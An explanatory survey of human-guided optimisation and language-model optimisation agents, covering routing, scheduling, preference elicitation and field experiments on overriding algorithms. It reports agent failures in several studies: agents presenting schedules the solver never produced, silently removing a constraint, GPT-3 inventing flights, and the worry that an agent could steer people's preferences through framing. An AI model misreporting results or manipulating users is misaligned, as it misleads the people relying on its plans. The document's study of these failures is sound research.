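*Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) summarises the project's results, including a test on standard routing problems for which the best known plans needed 11.5 trucks on average. Ninety minutes of computing followed by 90 minutes of human guidance produced plans with 11.88 trucks, which equalled the best results any single algorithm had achieved by 1999. Without guidance, the same software produced plans with 12.06 trucks after 20 hours. People therefore closed about a third of the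 gap between the unaided software and the best known plans, in much less time.

The software in that test used a very simple algorithm. In 2002, Klau and colleagues gave people a stronger one, tabu search, which accepts changes that make a plan worse and temporarily forbids undoing them. Seven students trained for two to four hours and then guided searches for ten minutes at a time on two problems. In Delivery, they tried to deliver as many packages as possible within a fixed driving distance. In Crossing, they rearranged a network diagram so that fewer lines crossed. The researchers compared each result with what tabu search found alone in up to two and a half hours.

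On average, the unaided search needed 61 minutes on Delivery and 79 minutes on Crossing to match ten minutes of guided search. The advantage was less secure than these averages suggest. The table compares 20 guided runs on each problem with increasingly long unaided runs. The average lead, calculated from the reported wins and losses, is in each problem's own points.

| Minutes of unaided search | Delivery: guided wins–losses | Average lead | Crossing: guided wins–losses–ties | Average lead |
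|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16–4 | 1.24 | 14–3–3 | 1.55 |
| 20 | 10–10 | 0.02 | 11–6–3 | −0.25 |
| 60 | 8–12 | −0.48 | 10–8–2 | −1.15 |
| 150 | 4–16 | −1.02 | 9–9–2 | −2.05 |

With equal time, guidance clearly helped, but by average score the unaided search caught up after about 20 minutes. The figures of 61 and 79 minutes are much higher because the computer took a very long time to match the guided result on some problems. On Crossing, people still won as often as they lost after 150 minutes, but their losses were about three times as large as their wins.

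In a second experiment, experienced users, including some of the researchers, had half an hour to improve plans that tabu search had already worked on for five hours. On job-shop scheduling, which assigns operations to machines, they reduced the average finishing time from 958 to 952.33, while ten more hours of unaided search reduced it to 954. They also did slightly better than the computer on Delivery. On Crossing, the computer did better on average, with 250.75 crossings against 251.13, because it found a much better layout for one problem. With only four to eight trials per problem, these differences are suggestive at most.

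People did better at packing rectangles into a strip. After two hours on sets of 49 to 97 rectangles, the software's packings were about 4 per cent taller than the best possible. Users then cut this gap by one percentage point in about 15 minutes on average. They could recognise a well-packed area, freeze it and have the computer work on the rest. Unlike the software, though, they had a target score. In a simplified protein-folding problem, by contrast, users found the algorithm hard to guide, perhaps because the geometry is unintuitive.

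### Choosing where to search and when to stop

Scott and her colleagues broke the user's job into parts. Three people with at least eight hours' experience of the routing system did each part separately.

Participants were good at deciding when to stop the algorithm. It could run for up to two minutes on each plan, and on average they stopped it after just under a minute. By then they had obtained 74 to 81 per cent of the improvement that the full two minutes would have given. A fixed limit of 60 seconds would have obtained 68 per cent, and a fixed limit of 90 seconds 80 per cent.

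The participants' choice of where to search helped mainly at first. For the first 30 to 40 seconds, all three participants' focused searches did better than a search of the whole plan. After two minutes, only one participant's search was still ahead. A narrow search finds the good changes in its region sooner but cannot find those outside it, so Scott and colleagues suggest that the software could gradually widen the search beyond the region the user chose.

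Participants did worst when they had to name the individual customers whose reassignment would improve the plan. They were right 16, 19 and 9 per cent of the time, whereas choosing at random would have been right about 11 per cent of the time. One called the task "brutal", and another said this was what the computer was good at.

In a follow-up, two newly trained users improved 68 per cent of plans with focused searches, compared with 56 per cent for unfocused ones. The two users often improved different plans, which suggests that two people might do better than one. However, none of these comparisons shows that a person is needed to choose the region. Scott and colleagues point out that they did not test automatic ways of setting the mobilities, and that computers might one day use the same strategies as the users.

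### What better algorithms did to the human part

The change to tabu search shows how this can happen. Ten minutes of guiding the simple algorithm produced better results than running it alone for two hours. Tabu search alone matched those guided results in 29 minutes on Delivery and 25 on Crossing. In the original design, the person's job was to help the search out of local minima, and tabu search did much of this without help.

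For some problems, exact methods find the best possible solution, so people cannot improve on it. Researchers had already computed the optimal layouts for the ten smaller Crossing diagrams. These layouts averaged 33.13 crossings, while five minutes of unaided tabu search had reached 37.9 at best. The Mitsubishi team also built an exact packing method that solved problems with 25 rectangles in 96 seconds on average.

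People's insights can also become part of the software. While making it easier for users to move a protein chain by hand, the team invented a kind of move in which one amino acid pulls its neighbours along. Without human guidance, tabu search using these moves then found better solutions than any previously published for the three longest test proteins.

The 2002 experiments ran unoptimised code on a 1,000-megahertz computer. If the same search ran a hundred times faster today, 70 minutes of searching would take 42 seconds, and a person might need that long just to look over the map. Guided searches would speed up too, but people would not think any faster. In 2009, Klau and colleagues left open whether guidance matters more or less as algorithms speed up. It probably matters less on problems of the size they tested, but a person who can see where to search may still help on very large ones.

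### Improving the search or correcting the model

The Mitsubishi researchers gave another reason for involving people, one that does not depend on computers being slow. They argued that an optimiser usually solves only an approximation of the real problem, and that people know more about the real problem than they can specify in advance.

The experiments did not test whether people can improve plans by supplying information that the model lacks. They scored every plan by the formal objective, such as the number of trucks or crossings. The Delivery customers were random points on a grid, so participants had no private information about them or missing constraints to add. The results therefore show only that people can contribute skill at searching. Kirkpatrick, Dilkina and Havens note that researchers have "broadly claimed" the benefits of combining users with solvers, partly because users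 may know of constraints missing from the model.

Reviews of interactive optimisation separate interaction that improves the search from interaction that enriches the model. Zhang, Pazour and colleagues, for example, classify methods by how they capture a decision-maker's knowledge and use it to refine the system. The same action can serve either purpose. A dispatcher may freeze a stop because that part of the route already looks good, or because the customer has asked for that driver. A useful test is whether the action would still matter if the optimiser could search perfectly. In that case, the dispatcher would need to freeze the stop only to meet the customer's request.

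### Adding and relaxing constraints

Liu, Dwyer and colleagues tested both kinds of interaction in *Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*. Ten people with no background in optimisation planned visits by three electricians to 12 customers. They could move customers by hand, lock a customer to an electrician, fix the order of two visits and ask the software to optimise again.

When the only goal was to reduce driving distance, eight of the ten participants improved the starting plan by hand, but none found the best one. With re-optimisation, all ten found it. On this small problem, the software needed no human help with the search.

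The later tasks included goals and conditions that the model lacked. When participants also had to balance the electricians' workloads, most found plans that gave each electrician four customers and were shorter than any of the starting plans. In another task, a customer refused to have a particular electrician. The software had no constraint for this, so most participants locked the customer to one of the other two. This satisfied the customer but was stricter than necessary, because it ruled out every plan that assigned them the other acceptable electrician.

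The hardest task was to replan after a truck had broken down. Nine participants found a valid plan, but the optimiser often reassigned customers to the broken truck because it did not account for the breakdown or the visits already made that morning. Some participants locked all 12 customers before re-optimising, which worked for only one of them. Three gave up on re-optimisation and finished by hand. People can have trouble even when they know exactly which constraint is missing, if the software cannot represent it.

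The experimenters told participants about these conditions, so the study shows that people could work a known constraint into a plan, but not whether they would have noticed the omission themselves. Liu and colleagues also report a usability score of 91 out of 100, but users can like a tool that doesn't improve their plans.

Sometimes no plan can meet every constraint, and someone has to choose which one to break. In *Human Performance in Solving Multi-UAV Over-Constrained Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problems*, Gupta, Borst and Mulder (2022) gave 16 students and staff at Delft University of Technology five minutes to reroute delivery drones by hand. New customers had appeared and one or two drones were low on battery. An optimiser had confirmed that no plan could serve every customer, bring every drone back and respect the limit on simultaneous landings at the depot.

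Without being told to, participants made different trade-offs depending on the cargo. When the drones carried medical supplies, participants served as many people as they could, even if this meant losing drones or exceeding the landing limit. When the drones carried coffee beans, participants brought them home and left some customers without a delivery. Some participants with medical supplies also arranged for a failing drone to come down on its last leg, close to the depot, where it would be easier to collect.

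Gupta and colleagues conclude that people bring ethical considerations that algorithms do not take into account by themselves. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the right constraint to relax depended on something the model left out. The optimiser could only report that there was no solution. If a designer had set separate penalties for an unserved patient and a lost drone, an optimiser could have made similar choices. Someone would still have had to choose the penalties, and participants' decisions could help.

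### Stating preferences in ordinary language

Clicking on customers one by one is a slow way to express a preference about a whole plan. In 2025, Mingwei Chen, Liang Ma and X. Wang developed a system that lets planners change assignments, constraints, objectives or whole solutions. Chen and Ma added a large language model in *Multi-Level Natural Language Interaction for Eliciting Implicit Preferences in Interactive Vehicle Routing* (2026), so that planners can say what they dislike about a plan.

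The example is a road-cleaning network with 156 stretches of road and three vehicles. The search algorithm keeps a table of probabilities P(i, k), each the chance of assigning task i to vehicle k when it generates a new plan. A task normally has a probability of about 0.95 of staying with its current vehicle. If the planner says that two roads need deep cleaning and only vehicle 3 can do it, the language model sets the probability to 1 for assigning those roads to vehicle 3. A remark about "the northern region" changes the probabilities for 32 tasks at once, and a request for a fairer workload shifts the probabilities for all tasks towards less busy vehicles. The language model here only steers the search, whereas some other language-model agents edit the optimisation model itself.

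The starting plan took 13.24 hours of work in total, with a gap of 3.05 hours between the busiest and least busy vehicles. The results after each request were:

| Request | Total hours | Workload gap in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two roads to vehicle 3 | 13.14 | 2.52 |
| All northern roads to vehicle 2 | 13.28 | 1.22 |
| More balanced workload | 13.87 | 0.91 |
| All three requests together | 13.21 | 0.97 |

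Both figures in the last row are better than at the start, but some of the gain came from searching further rather than from the planner's preferences. Added constraints cannot improve the best achievable score, so the starting plan must have been well short of the best. Chen and Ma do not report how much the algorithm would have improved the plan in the same time without any requests. They also wrote the planner's remarks themselves, so these are demonstrations rather than a user study. The demonstrations show that the software can act on a preference once somebody has stated it, but how often it misreads real planners remains to be tested.

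Solvers are also getting better at using preferences that have already been stated. Hua, Berto and colleagues, in *USPR*, describe a learned route planner that accepts preferences about which vehicle should serve which client. Earlier learned planners needed retraining whenever the pattern of preferences changed. A person still has to notice a preference and state it.

### Why several good plans can be better than one

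Since seeing a plan can remind people of a requirement, it may help to show them several plans that score almost as well as the best. Suppose each plan has a 30 per cent chance of meeting a condition that nobody has stated, and that these chances are independent. The probability that at least one of n plans meets it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)ⁿ.

A single plan passes 30 per cent of the time, while at least one of five plans passes 83 per cent of the time. If the plans score nearly the same, the organisation loses very little by letting someone choose among them. That person only has to recognise a plan that meets the condition, without having to describe the condition in advance.

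The chances may be far from independent, because the same optimiser produced all five plans from the same incomplete model. If violating the condition saves time, the best-scoring plans will all tend to violate it. In the courier's case, the fastest round takes 212 minutes, and the round that lets the night worker at number 14 sleep takes 219. Software that shows only rounds within 3 per cent of the fastest will stop at about 218 minutes, so however many rounds it shows, all of them will wake that customer.

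In an intermediate case, where the five plans pass or fail together half the time and independently the other half, the chance that at least one passes is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 83, or about 57 per cent. To raise that chance, the software has to look for plans that differ in ways people might care about, and may have to accept somewhat worse scores. Liu and colleagues chose starting plans that differed as much as possible in the sequence of visits. That is a reasonable guess, but two rounds can visit most customers in a different order and still both reach number 14 before noon.

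The participants made only limited use of the alternative plans saved in the gallery. They rated the gallery 3 out of 5 on average, and most worked on one plan at a time. However, when they had a list of customer requests to meet, eight of the ten looked through the gallery for a good starting point. Three who got stuck on the broken-down truck problem did better after switching to another plan. The problems were small and the time limits short, so the gallery may be more useful for larger decisions with several competing goals.

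Plans that all fail can still be useful if they prompt someone to explain what is wrong. A courier who sees five rounds that all deliver to number 14 in the morning may mention the night shift. The dispatcher can then add that constraint, and the next search will find the 219-minute round.

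## Finding unstated preferences through conversation

A dispatcher who hears about the night shift still has to turn the courier's remark into a constraint. A language model can now do this. An optimisation agent is a language model that uses a person's remarks to change the objective or the constraints, calls an optimiser and explains the result.

Suppose a school district wants every school to start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The principal of Everett Middle School sees a draft that moves its start from 8:00 to 7:50 and says that "mornings are hard for our families". The agent might ask whether 7:50 is too early. If the principal says yes, the agent adds the constraint

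x(Everett, 7:50) = 0,

where x(q, t) is 1 if school q starts at time t and 0 otherwise. With the figures from the test problem described below, the optimiser can then move Everett to 8:40 and leave the other nine schools alone. The largest number of students starting at once falls from 2,565 to 2,537, and the average change from current start times rises from 8.5 to 11.5 minutes. The agent reports this, and the principal can accept the plan or object again. A parent who has to drop off a child before work might use the same words to ask for an earlier start, so the agent's question matters.

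Much of the earlier work on language models and optimisers used one-shot formulation, in which a person describes the whole problem once and the model translates it for a solver. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six computing jobs, four rules about their order and a preferred deadline for each job. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the schedule itself, it broke one of the rules. When it wrote code for an exact solver, the resulting schedule obeyed every rule and missed only one deadline, which no schedule could have met. Across three families of problems, more than 80 per cent of solutions passed an independent check in some cases.

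This works well only if the person can state every constraint at the start.

### A simulated school district

Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, measured how much a conversation adds. They used a small version of a real timetable project in San Francisco, with ten schools, 5,857 students and three start times, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible schedules. The agent's basic model minimises a weighted sum of the peak load (the largest number of students starting at once) and the average change in start times.

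Thousands of conversations with real people would have been expensive and hard to repeat, so language models played the parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators. Each simulated stakeholder judged a schedule s by a hidden utility function,

U(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + w₃f₃(s),

with weights that add up to 1. The first term is about the stakeholder's own school. For someone who wants an early start, f₁ is 1 at 7:50, 0.5 at 8:40 and 0 at 9:30, and for someone who wants a late start the order is reversed. The second term, f₂, is 1 if the peak load stays within the stakeholder's limit and 0 otherwise, and f₃ does the same for the average change.

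Drossman and colleagues wrote 109 of these functions, starting from different schedules so that the stakeholders would want different things. They combined each function with two ways of speaking, vague and precise, and two kinds of feedback, which made 436 stakeholders. Some stakeholders could check only whether a schedule was the best they could get, while others also learned which of their wishes it met. A conversation succeeded if it reached a schedule with the highest utility the stakeholder could attain. The score is the utility reached divided by that maximum.

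| | Success, vague speakers | Success, precise speakers | Success, all | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft schedule | | | 8.3% | 0.56 |
| One exchange | 15.6% | 17.9% | 16.7% | 0.70 |
| One exchange, told to share everything | 19.3% | 33.5% | 26.3% | 0.75 |
| Conversation | 56.9% | 73.4% | 65.1% | 0.93 |

Telling stakeholders to share everything at once nearly doubled the success rate of those who spoke precisely but hardly helped those who spoke vaguely. Even the precise speakers succeeded only a third of the time, partly because they did not know which of their wishes were compatible. They often mentioned a limit only after seeing a schedule that broke it.

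Some of the benefit may come from having more attempts. The agent called the solver 6.2 times per conversation on average. If six independent attempts each had a 16.7 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.833⁶ = 67 per cent of the time, about as often as the conversations did. Attempts for the same stakeholder are not independent, so this calculation doesn't show that the talking was useless. But a fairer comparison would include an agent that showed six different schedules and ignored the replies.

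The first row of the table shows the optimiser alone, judged by what each stakeholder wanted, but no row shows a person alone. The results therefore cannot show that a person and the optimiser do better together than either does alone. Each stakeholder also got their own schedule, but a district has to choose one for everybody.

### What the agent may change

In the same study, Drossman and colleagues compared four ways of building the agent, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

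| Agent | Success | Average score | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot that writes its own code | 31.4% | 0.81 | 8.8 |
| Writes code, starts with a description of the problem | 50.2% | 0.84 | 6.3 |
| Same, with solver output as a readable timetable | 54.8% | 0.88 | 6.1 |
| Fixed tools instead of code, with description and readable timetable | 65.1% | 0.93 | 6.5 |

The plain chatbot often tried schedules one by one instead of optimising. This can work with 59,049 schedules but not with the number a real district would have. Agents that received raw solver output sometimes misread it and presented a schedule the solver had not produced.

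Agents that wrote code could also damage the model without anyone noticing. In one conversation, the agent offered to see what would happen if some schools had no start time. The simulated principal agreed, and the agent removed the rule that McCoppin, one of the schools, must have a start time. The tool-based agent could not make this mistake because its tools only let it set or forbid a school's start time, change the weight on an objective, cap an objective, or remove a constraint it had added.

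Those tools also limit what a person can contribute. If two schools shared a sports field and had to finish at different times, the agent would have no direct way to add that condition. The simulated stakeholders never raised such a condition because their utility functions covered only start times, peak load and average change, all of which the model already measured. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can find people's limits and priorities for quantities the model already measures. Discovering a constraint that no designer anticipated is harder. An agent that writes code might do it better, but with a greater risk of errors that go unnoticed.

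Newer language models reduced the advantage of the specialised agent:

| Language model | Success, tool-based agent | Success, plain chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.1% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 44.7% |

With GPT-5, the tool-based agent called the solver more than twice as often as with GPT-4.1 but did not succeed more often. Drossman and colleagues wrote the agent's instructions for GPT-4.1 and note that these might need updating. The plain chatbot searched more systematically with GPT-5 but still by trial and error, so its gains might not carry over to a district with hundreds of schools.

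### Turning remarks into trade-offs

When someone asks for shorter delays, an agent must also work out how much they would give up to get them. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes an agent for this purpose, built at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway. The agent works with a fixed list of objectives and translates each request into solver settings, such as weights, a strict order of priority or a target for each objective. It keeps a record of earlier plans and reactions rather than fitting a statistical model of the person's preferences, and this record lets it interpret a request for something between two previous plans.

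Ceyhan tried it on past data from a city with 349 orders and 284 couriers. The first four requests gave these totals, in minutes:

| Request | Delivery delay | Travel to pickups |
|---|---|---|
| A balanced plan | 166 | 340 |
| Minimise delivery delay | 144 | 381 |
| Minimise pickup travel | 368 | 286 |
| A plan between the last two | 177 | 329 |

The user could see that removing the last 22 minutes of delay from the balanced plan would add 41 minutes of travel. People may find it easier to judge this trade-off than to choose a weight in advance.

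In a second city, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay, but the agent gave delay a weight of only 80 per cent, and later 90 per cent. It gave delay absolute priority only when the user asked for the "lexicographic method", the technical name for a strict order of priority. The error did little harm here, because the delay was 285 minutes with either the 90 per cent weight or absolute priority. But the user had to know the technical term to correct it. ParetoChat shows how it translates each request, which at least makes such errors visible.

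Ceyhan also tested the agent with a simulated decision-maker that did not know its own utility function and could see only a score for each plan. This is closer to a person who recognises a good plan but cannot describe one. The simulated decision-maker looked at five to seven plans on average with ParetoChat, compared with nine to 25 with two established interactive methods that require the decision-maker to set numerical targets or classify each objective. With a linear utility function, ParetoChat came closest on average to the best attainable utility on two-objective knapsack problems, which involve choosing items within a weight limit. It did worst on the other type of two-objective problem, although all three methods came very close to the best attainable utility. With a nonlinear function, it did worst on all four types of problem. On a three-objective problem with a linear function,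 ParetoChat found the best plan in one run out of 30, but in nine out of 30 when the decision-maker was told to continue for at least 15 rounds.

Sometimes nobody knows how a plan will turn out until they have tried it. An engineer who changes the thickness of a car's structure, for example, has to run a crash simulation to see the effect. For such problems, Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, combine a language model with Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses a statistical model of past results to choose the next experiments. After each batch of experiments, the language model asks the decision-maker questions. It then goes through pairs of results and uses the answers to judge which result in each pair the person would prefer. A statistical model of utility, g, treats these judgements as fallible. The probability that the person prefers result y to result y′ is

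Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ is the amount of noise. If λ is 1 and the two utilities differ by 1, the probability is 76 per cent. If they differ by 3, it is 98 per cent. The method updates g after each round and picks new experiments that look promising or informative.

A single remark can show which design the engineer prefers in many pairs, and 15 designs form 105 pairs. If the engineer says that any car under a certain weight is light enough and that safety then matters most, the language model can rank most of the designs tested so far. Averaged over ten test problems, one message per round did as well as or better than eight to 16 direct comparisons or exact utility scores per round, though the advantage faded with more rounds. A language model that chose the experiments itself sometimes started well but generally improved little afterwards.

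In these tests, another language model played the decision-maker, using a written description of the true utility function. It could therefore explain the general shape of its preferences, which many real people would find difficult.

### Scheduling and planning with real people

In *I Want It That Way* (Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023), 64 employees of a large technology company spent a week recording the meetings they arranged. For each meeting, they wrote down their initial request, looked at the times their usual calendar software suggested and explained what else they wanted. The 114 meetings produced 211 stated preferences. The initial request left out the length of the meeting in 57 per cent of cases and the period in which it should take place in 28 per cent.

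Just over half of the preferences were about the day or the time of day. Others concerned picking up a child, having a break between meetings or protecting time for focused work. Participants also knew things that were not in anyone's calendar, such as a colleague's real working hours. Many of these were missing constraints that people noticed for themselves when they saw a suggestion. The school simulation could not test whether people would do this.

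Lawless and colleagues then built MeetMate, an agent that turns each of a user's remarks into a short program that checks whether a meeting time is acceptable. It ranks these constraints by importance, placing "need" above "if possible", and picks the time with the highest weighted total. Because diary-keepers had complained about back-to-back suggestions on the same day, it can also offer several times that score about equally well but are far apart.

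The translation was fairly accurate even with GPT-4. Of the times its programs accepted, about 96 per cent met the preference, and the programs found 94 per cent of all the times that met it. GPT-4 was worse at judging whether the system had the information needed to apply a preference, and got this wrong in about one case in five.

Ten of the diary-keepers later used MeetMate, running on GPT-3, to arrange meetings for an invented company. Lawless and colleagues report that participants developed their preferences while evaluating suggestions, and that contrasting suggestions gave them a sense of control and made deciding more efficient. The study explored designs and did not measure whether participants chose better times than they would have without MeetMate.

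*Decision-Oriented Dialogue for Human-AI Collaboration* (Lin, Tomlin and colleagues, 2023) measured the quality of decisions by giving participants predefined preferences. The tasks were assigning reviewers to papers, planning a day out in a city and coordinating flights for two travellers. In 409 conversations between people, which typically took about eight minutes, participants reached roughly 90 per cent of the best possible score on the first two tasks and nearly 100 per cent on the third. A short conversation can therefore convey enough about people's preferences to find a plan close to the best.

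Thirteen people then held 77 conversations with GPT-3 as the assistant, which were longer and led to worse decisions. GPT-3 asked general questions, such as whether the user had any other preferences, when a specific question would have narrowed the choice. It also invented flights and ignored statements that a traveller could not fly on a Friday. Its proposals were often only slightly better than random ones because it tried to combine the information itself instead of giving the problem to an optimiser. Current agents avoid much of this behaviour, but asking the right question is still a separate skill from solving the resulting problem.

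### Learning the goal by watching

An assistant can also learn what someone wants from their actions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created an assistance game in which a person and an AI assistant build a house together in a world like the video game Minecraft. Only the person knows what the house should look like, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both partners gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change.

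A standard learning method failed because the assistant, not knowing the goal, at first placed most blocks wrongly and concluded that it should build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and which changes will earn points, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. The results with a simulated builder were:

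| | Share of house completed | Builder's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Builder alone | 70.8% | 200 |
| With standard learning method | 71.6% | 203 |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case, the assistant had built the walls too high. The player broke a single block, in effect stating a height limit without words, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the other blocks above it.

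This is augmentation. Complementarity is easy to achieve here because the assistant cannot work out what to build without the person. As in the other experiments, the goal already existed, and the assistant only had to find it.

### Discovering a preference or changing it

Real people may not have a settled preference for an agent to find. One of the simulated conversations published by Drossman and colleagues shows why this matters. A parent at Ortega, a pre-kindergarten, objects to the draft's 9:30 start and asks for something earlier. The parent's hidden table gives 0.252 for a 7:50 start and 0.126 for 8:40, plus 0.416 if the average change is at most 11.5 minutes and 0.332 if the peak load is at most 2,500 students. No schedule can achieve more than 0.748. The main schedules in the conversation were:

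| Ortega's start | Average change in minutes | Peak load | Parent's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 (draft) | 8.5 | 2,565 | 0.416 |
| 7:50 | 19.5 | 2,453 | 0.584 |
| 8:40 | 11.5 | 2,565 | 0.542 |
| 8:40 | 14.5 | 2,560 | 0.126 |
| 9:30 (final) | 11.5 | 2,453 | 0.748 |

The parent happily accepted the 9:30 start they had first opposed. The final schedule is the draft with two high schools' times swapped. Drossman and colleagues see this as an example of interaction revealing a preference, and they are right about this parent, because the table existed from the start. But the transcript could look exactly the same if an agent had talked a real parent out of what they wanted.

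The agent also made a mistake that the parent could not have detected. It said that, with Ortega at 8:40, allowing an average change of up to 20 minutes would not reduce the peak load further. According to the enrolment figures, swapping the two high schools and moving James Lick Middle School to 7:50 would have reduced the peak to 2,406, with an average change of 17.5 minutes. The mistake made no difference to a parent whose limit was 11.5 minutes, but one who cared mainly about crowding would have given up on a lower peak that was attainable.

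Unlike real people, the simulated stakeholders could also check whether a schedule was the best they could get. They were instructed not to stop before they reached it, although some did. Among vague speakers who could check only whether they had reached the best schedule, the tool-based agent's success rate was 44 per cent. Drossman and colleagues attribute the advantage of conversation to "genuine preference discovery", but every stakeholder had its utility table from the first turn. The stakeholders discovered which of their wishes they could satisfy together. Real people need to learn that too, but they may also change what they want.

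There is some evidence that people's preferences change as they choose. Lawless and colleagues cite research showing that after people choose an option, they tend to value its features more and those of the rejected options less. Ceyhan draws on a 1997 review by Korhonen and Wallenius, who reported that users of interactive methods return to plans they had discarded and often stop after a few rounds, possibly because they are tired. The plan they choose may depend on where they started and the order in which they saw the alternatives. Two honest agents could therefore lead the same person to different plans, and the person might be satisfied with either.

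An agent can also influence the outcome by how it describes a plan. It could tell the courier that the quiet round takes 3 per cent longer, or that it takes up 30 more hours of company time a year. Both are true if the courier works 260 days a year, but the second makes the extra time needed to protect the night worker's sleep sound much greater.

Researchers could measure this influence by randomly varying the first plan people see, or the wording of the trade-offs, and comparing the plans they accept. If people who start from different plans accept different ones, the agent is partly shaping the preferences it appears to find. Asking the same people to choose again a week later, from unlabelled plans and without the agent, would show whether those preferences last.

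## Field experiments on overriding deployed algorithms

An organisation that lets its staff change an algorithm's decisions can test whether this helps. It lets chance determine which decisions they may change, or which version of the algorithm they work with, and compares the outcomes. Retailers, warehouses and public agencies have run seven field experiments of this general kind on working systems:

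| Setting | Arrangements compared | Main yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Removing car parts from shops | Algorithm alone; merchants may override it | Profit over 12 months |
| Forecasting demand for car parts | Algorithm's forecast; forecast adjusted by merchants | Profit |
| Fashion prices (two experiments) | Human price changes blocked; allowed | Profit over about two weeks |
| Packing orders | Original algorithm; one that anticipates packers' changes | Changes of box, packing time |
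| Legal cases in Peru | Algorithm assigns cases; managers assign them | Cases closed by the end of the year |
| Child protection | Workers without a risk score; workers with one | Children's hospital visits |

Most of these comparisons leave out one of the arrangements needed to show complementarity. The retailers did not test their staff without an algorithm, so their experiments show only whether people improved on it. The child protection agency tested how staff decided with the algorithm's help, but researchers had to simulate what the algorithm would have done alone.

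### Car parts that merchants refused to drop

A shop that sells replacement car parts has to choose its stock carefully, because the stock typically takes about a year to sell and customers won't wait for a back order. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with an American chain whose merchants make this choice for stores across the country. The chain had built a tool that forecast demand for each part in each store and flagged poor sellers for removal. Merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations.

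For 12 months, the chain followed the merchants' overrides in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the others. The trial covered more than 30,000 products. Overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but raised it by more than 23 per cent for products in their growth stage (those new to the market). Merchants lost money on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range.

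George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) gives a likely reason. While a car is under warranty, its dealer does the repairs and buys parts directly from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns which new parts are in demand before independent shops have any sales records. In interviews, merchants said they often exchanged such information with suppliers. Laboratory experimenters create this kind of private information on purpose. The chain did not vary what merchants heard, so the experiment cannot confirm the explanation.

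Despite the overall loss, the chain could still benefit from following some overrides. Suppose new products bring in 5 per cent of profit. Overrides must then have reduced profit on all other products by about 7.3 per cent to produce the overall result. If the chain followed overrides only for new products, its total profit would be about 1.2 per cent higher than with the tool alone.

A year's profit also leaves out some reasons for keeping a part. A merchant might stock a slow seller so that local garages learn that the shop always has what they need. If the garages' loyalty took several years to increase profit, the merchant's decision would count as a mistake in the experiment.

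### Adjusting the forecast before the algorithm decides

In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, merchants intervened at an earlier stage, adjusting the demand forecasts before an inventory algorithm used them. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, compared the results with those from the algorithm's own forecasts. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, and adjustment raised profitability by 4.92 per cent on average.

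Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix shows when an adjustment makes a forecast less noisy. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the merchant's change to it. The variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η),

so the change reduces the variance only when

cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

Suppose the algorithm forecasts ten sales too many for one part and ten too few for another. A merchant who moves both forecasts by six in the right direction reduces each error to four. Moving them by 25 overshoots and leaves errors of 15, which is worse than making no change. In the experiment, the merchants' changes added about 2,360 to the variance of the forecast errors, but their tendency to offset the algorithm's errors removed about 4,130. Correcting a general bias contributed almost nothing to the improvement.

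The improvement in accuracy came from particular kinds of product. The figures below are mean squared errors, scaled by the number of stores:

| Products | Algorithm's forecast | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|
| High margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |

Only the improvements for high-margin and new products were statistically significant. Among established products, merchants changed the forecasts for high-margin parts by 17 per cent on average, compared with 13 per cent for the rest, which suggests that they put more effort into the parts that mattered most.

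This also explains how profit can rise when average accuracy does not. For established products, adjustment improved forecasts of high-margin parts and worsened forecasts of low-margin parts. These changes cancelled out in the average error, but the high-margin parts brought in far more money. The top tenth of all products by gross margin accounted for about two thirds of the total gain from adjustment. Further down, between the tenth and fortieth percentiles, adjustment reduced profit. The chain might therefore earn even more by asking merchants not to adjust forecasts for established, low-margin parts.

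### Changing the input or the output

The two results suggest that merchants should correct the forecast and leave the decision to the algorithm. A small example shows why this could work. Space for a part costs $30 a year in each store, and each sale earns $12, so the algorithm stocks the part wherever it expects more than 2.5 sales a year. A supplier correctly tells the merchant that demand in every store will be 50% higher than the records suggest.

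| Store | Algorithm's forecast | Actual average sales | Profit if stocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | −$12 |
| B | 2 | 3 | $6 |
| C | 3 | 4.5 | $24 |

Left alone, the algorithm stocks the part only in store C and earns $24. A merchant who overrides it by keeping the part in all three stores earns only $18, even though the merchant's information was correct. If the merchant instead raises each forecast by half, the algorithm stocks the part in B and C and earns $30. The merchant knew something about demand but could not work out what it meant for every store, and that calculation is much harder for a chain with hundreds of stores.

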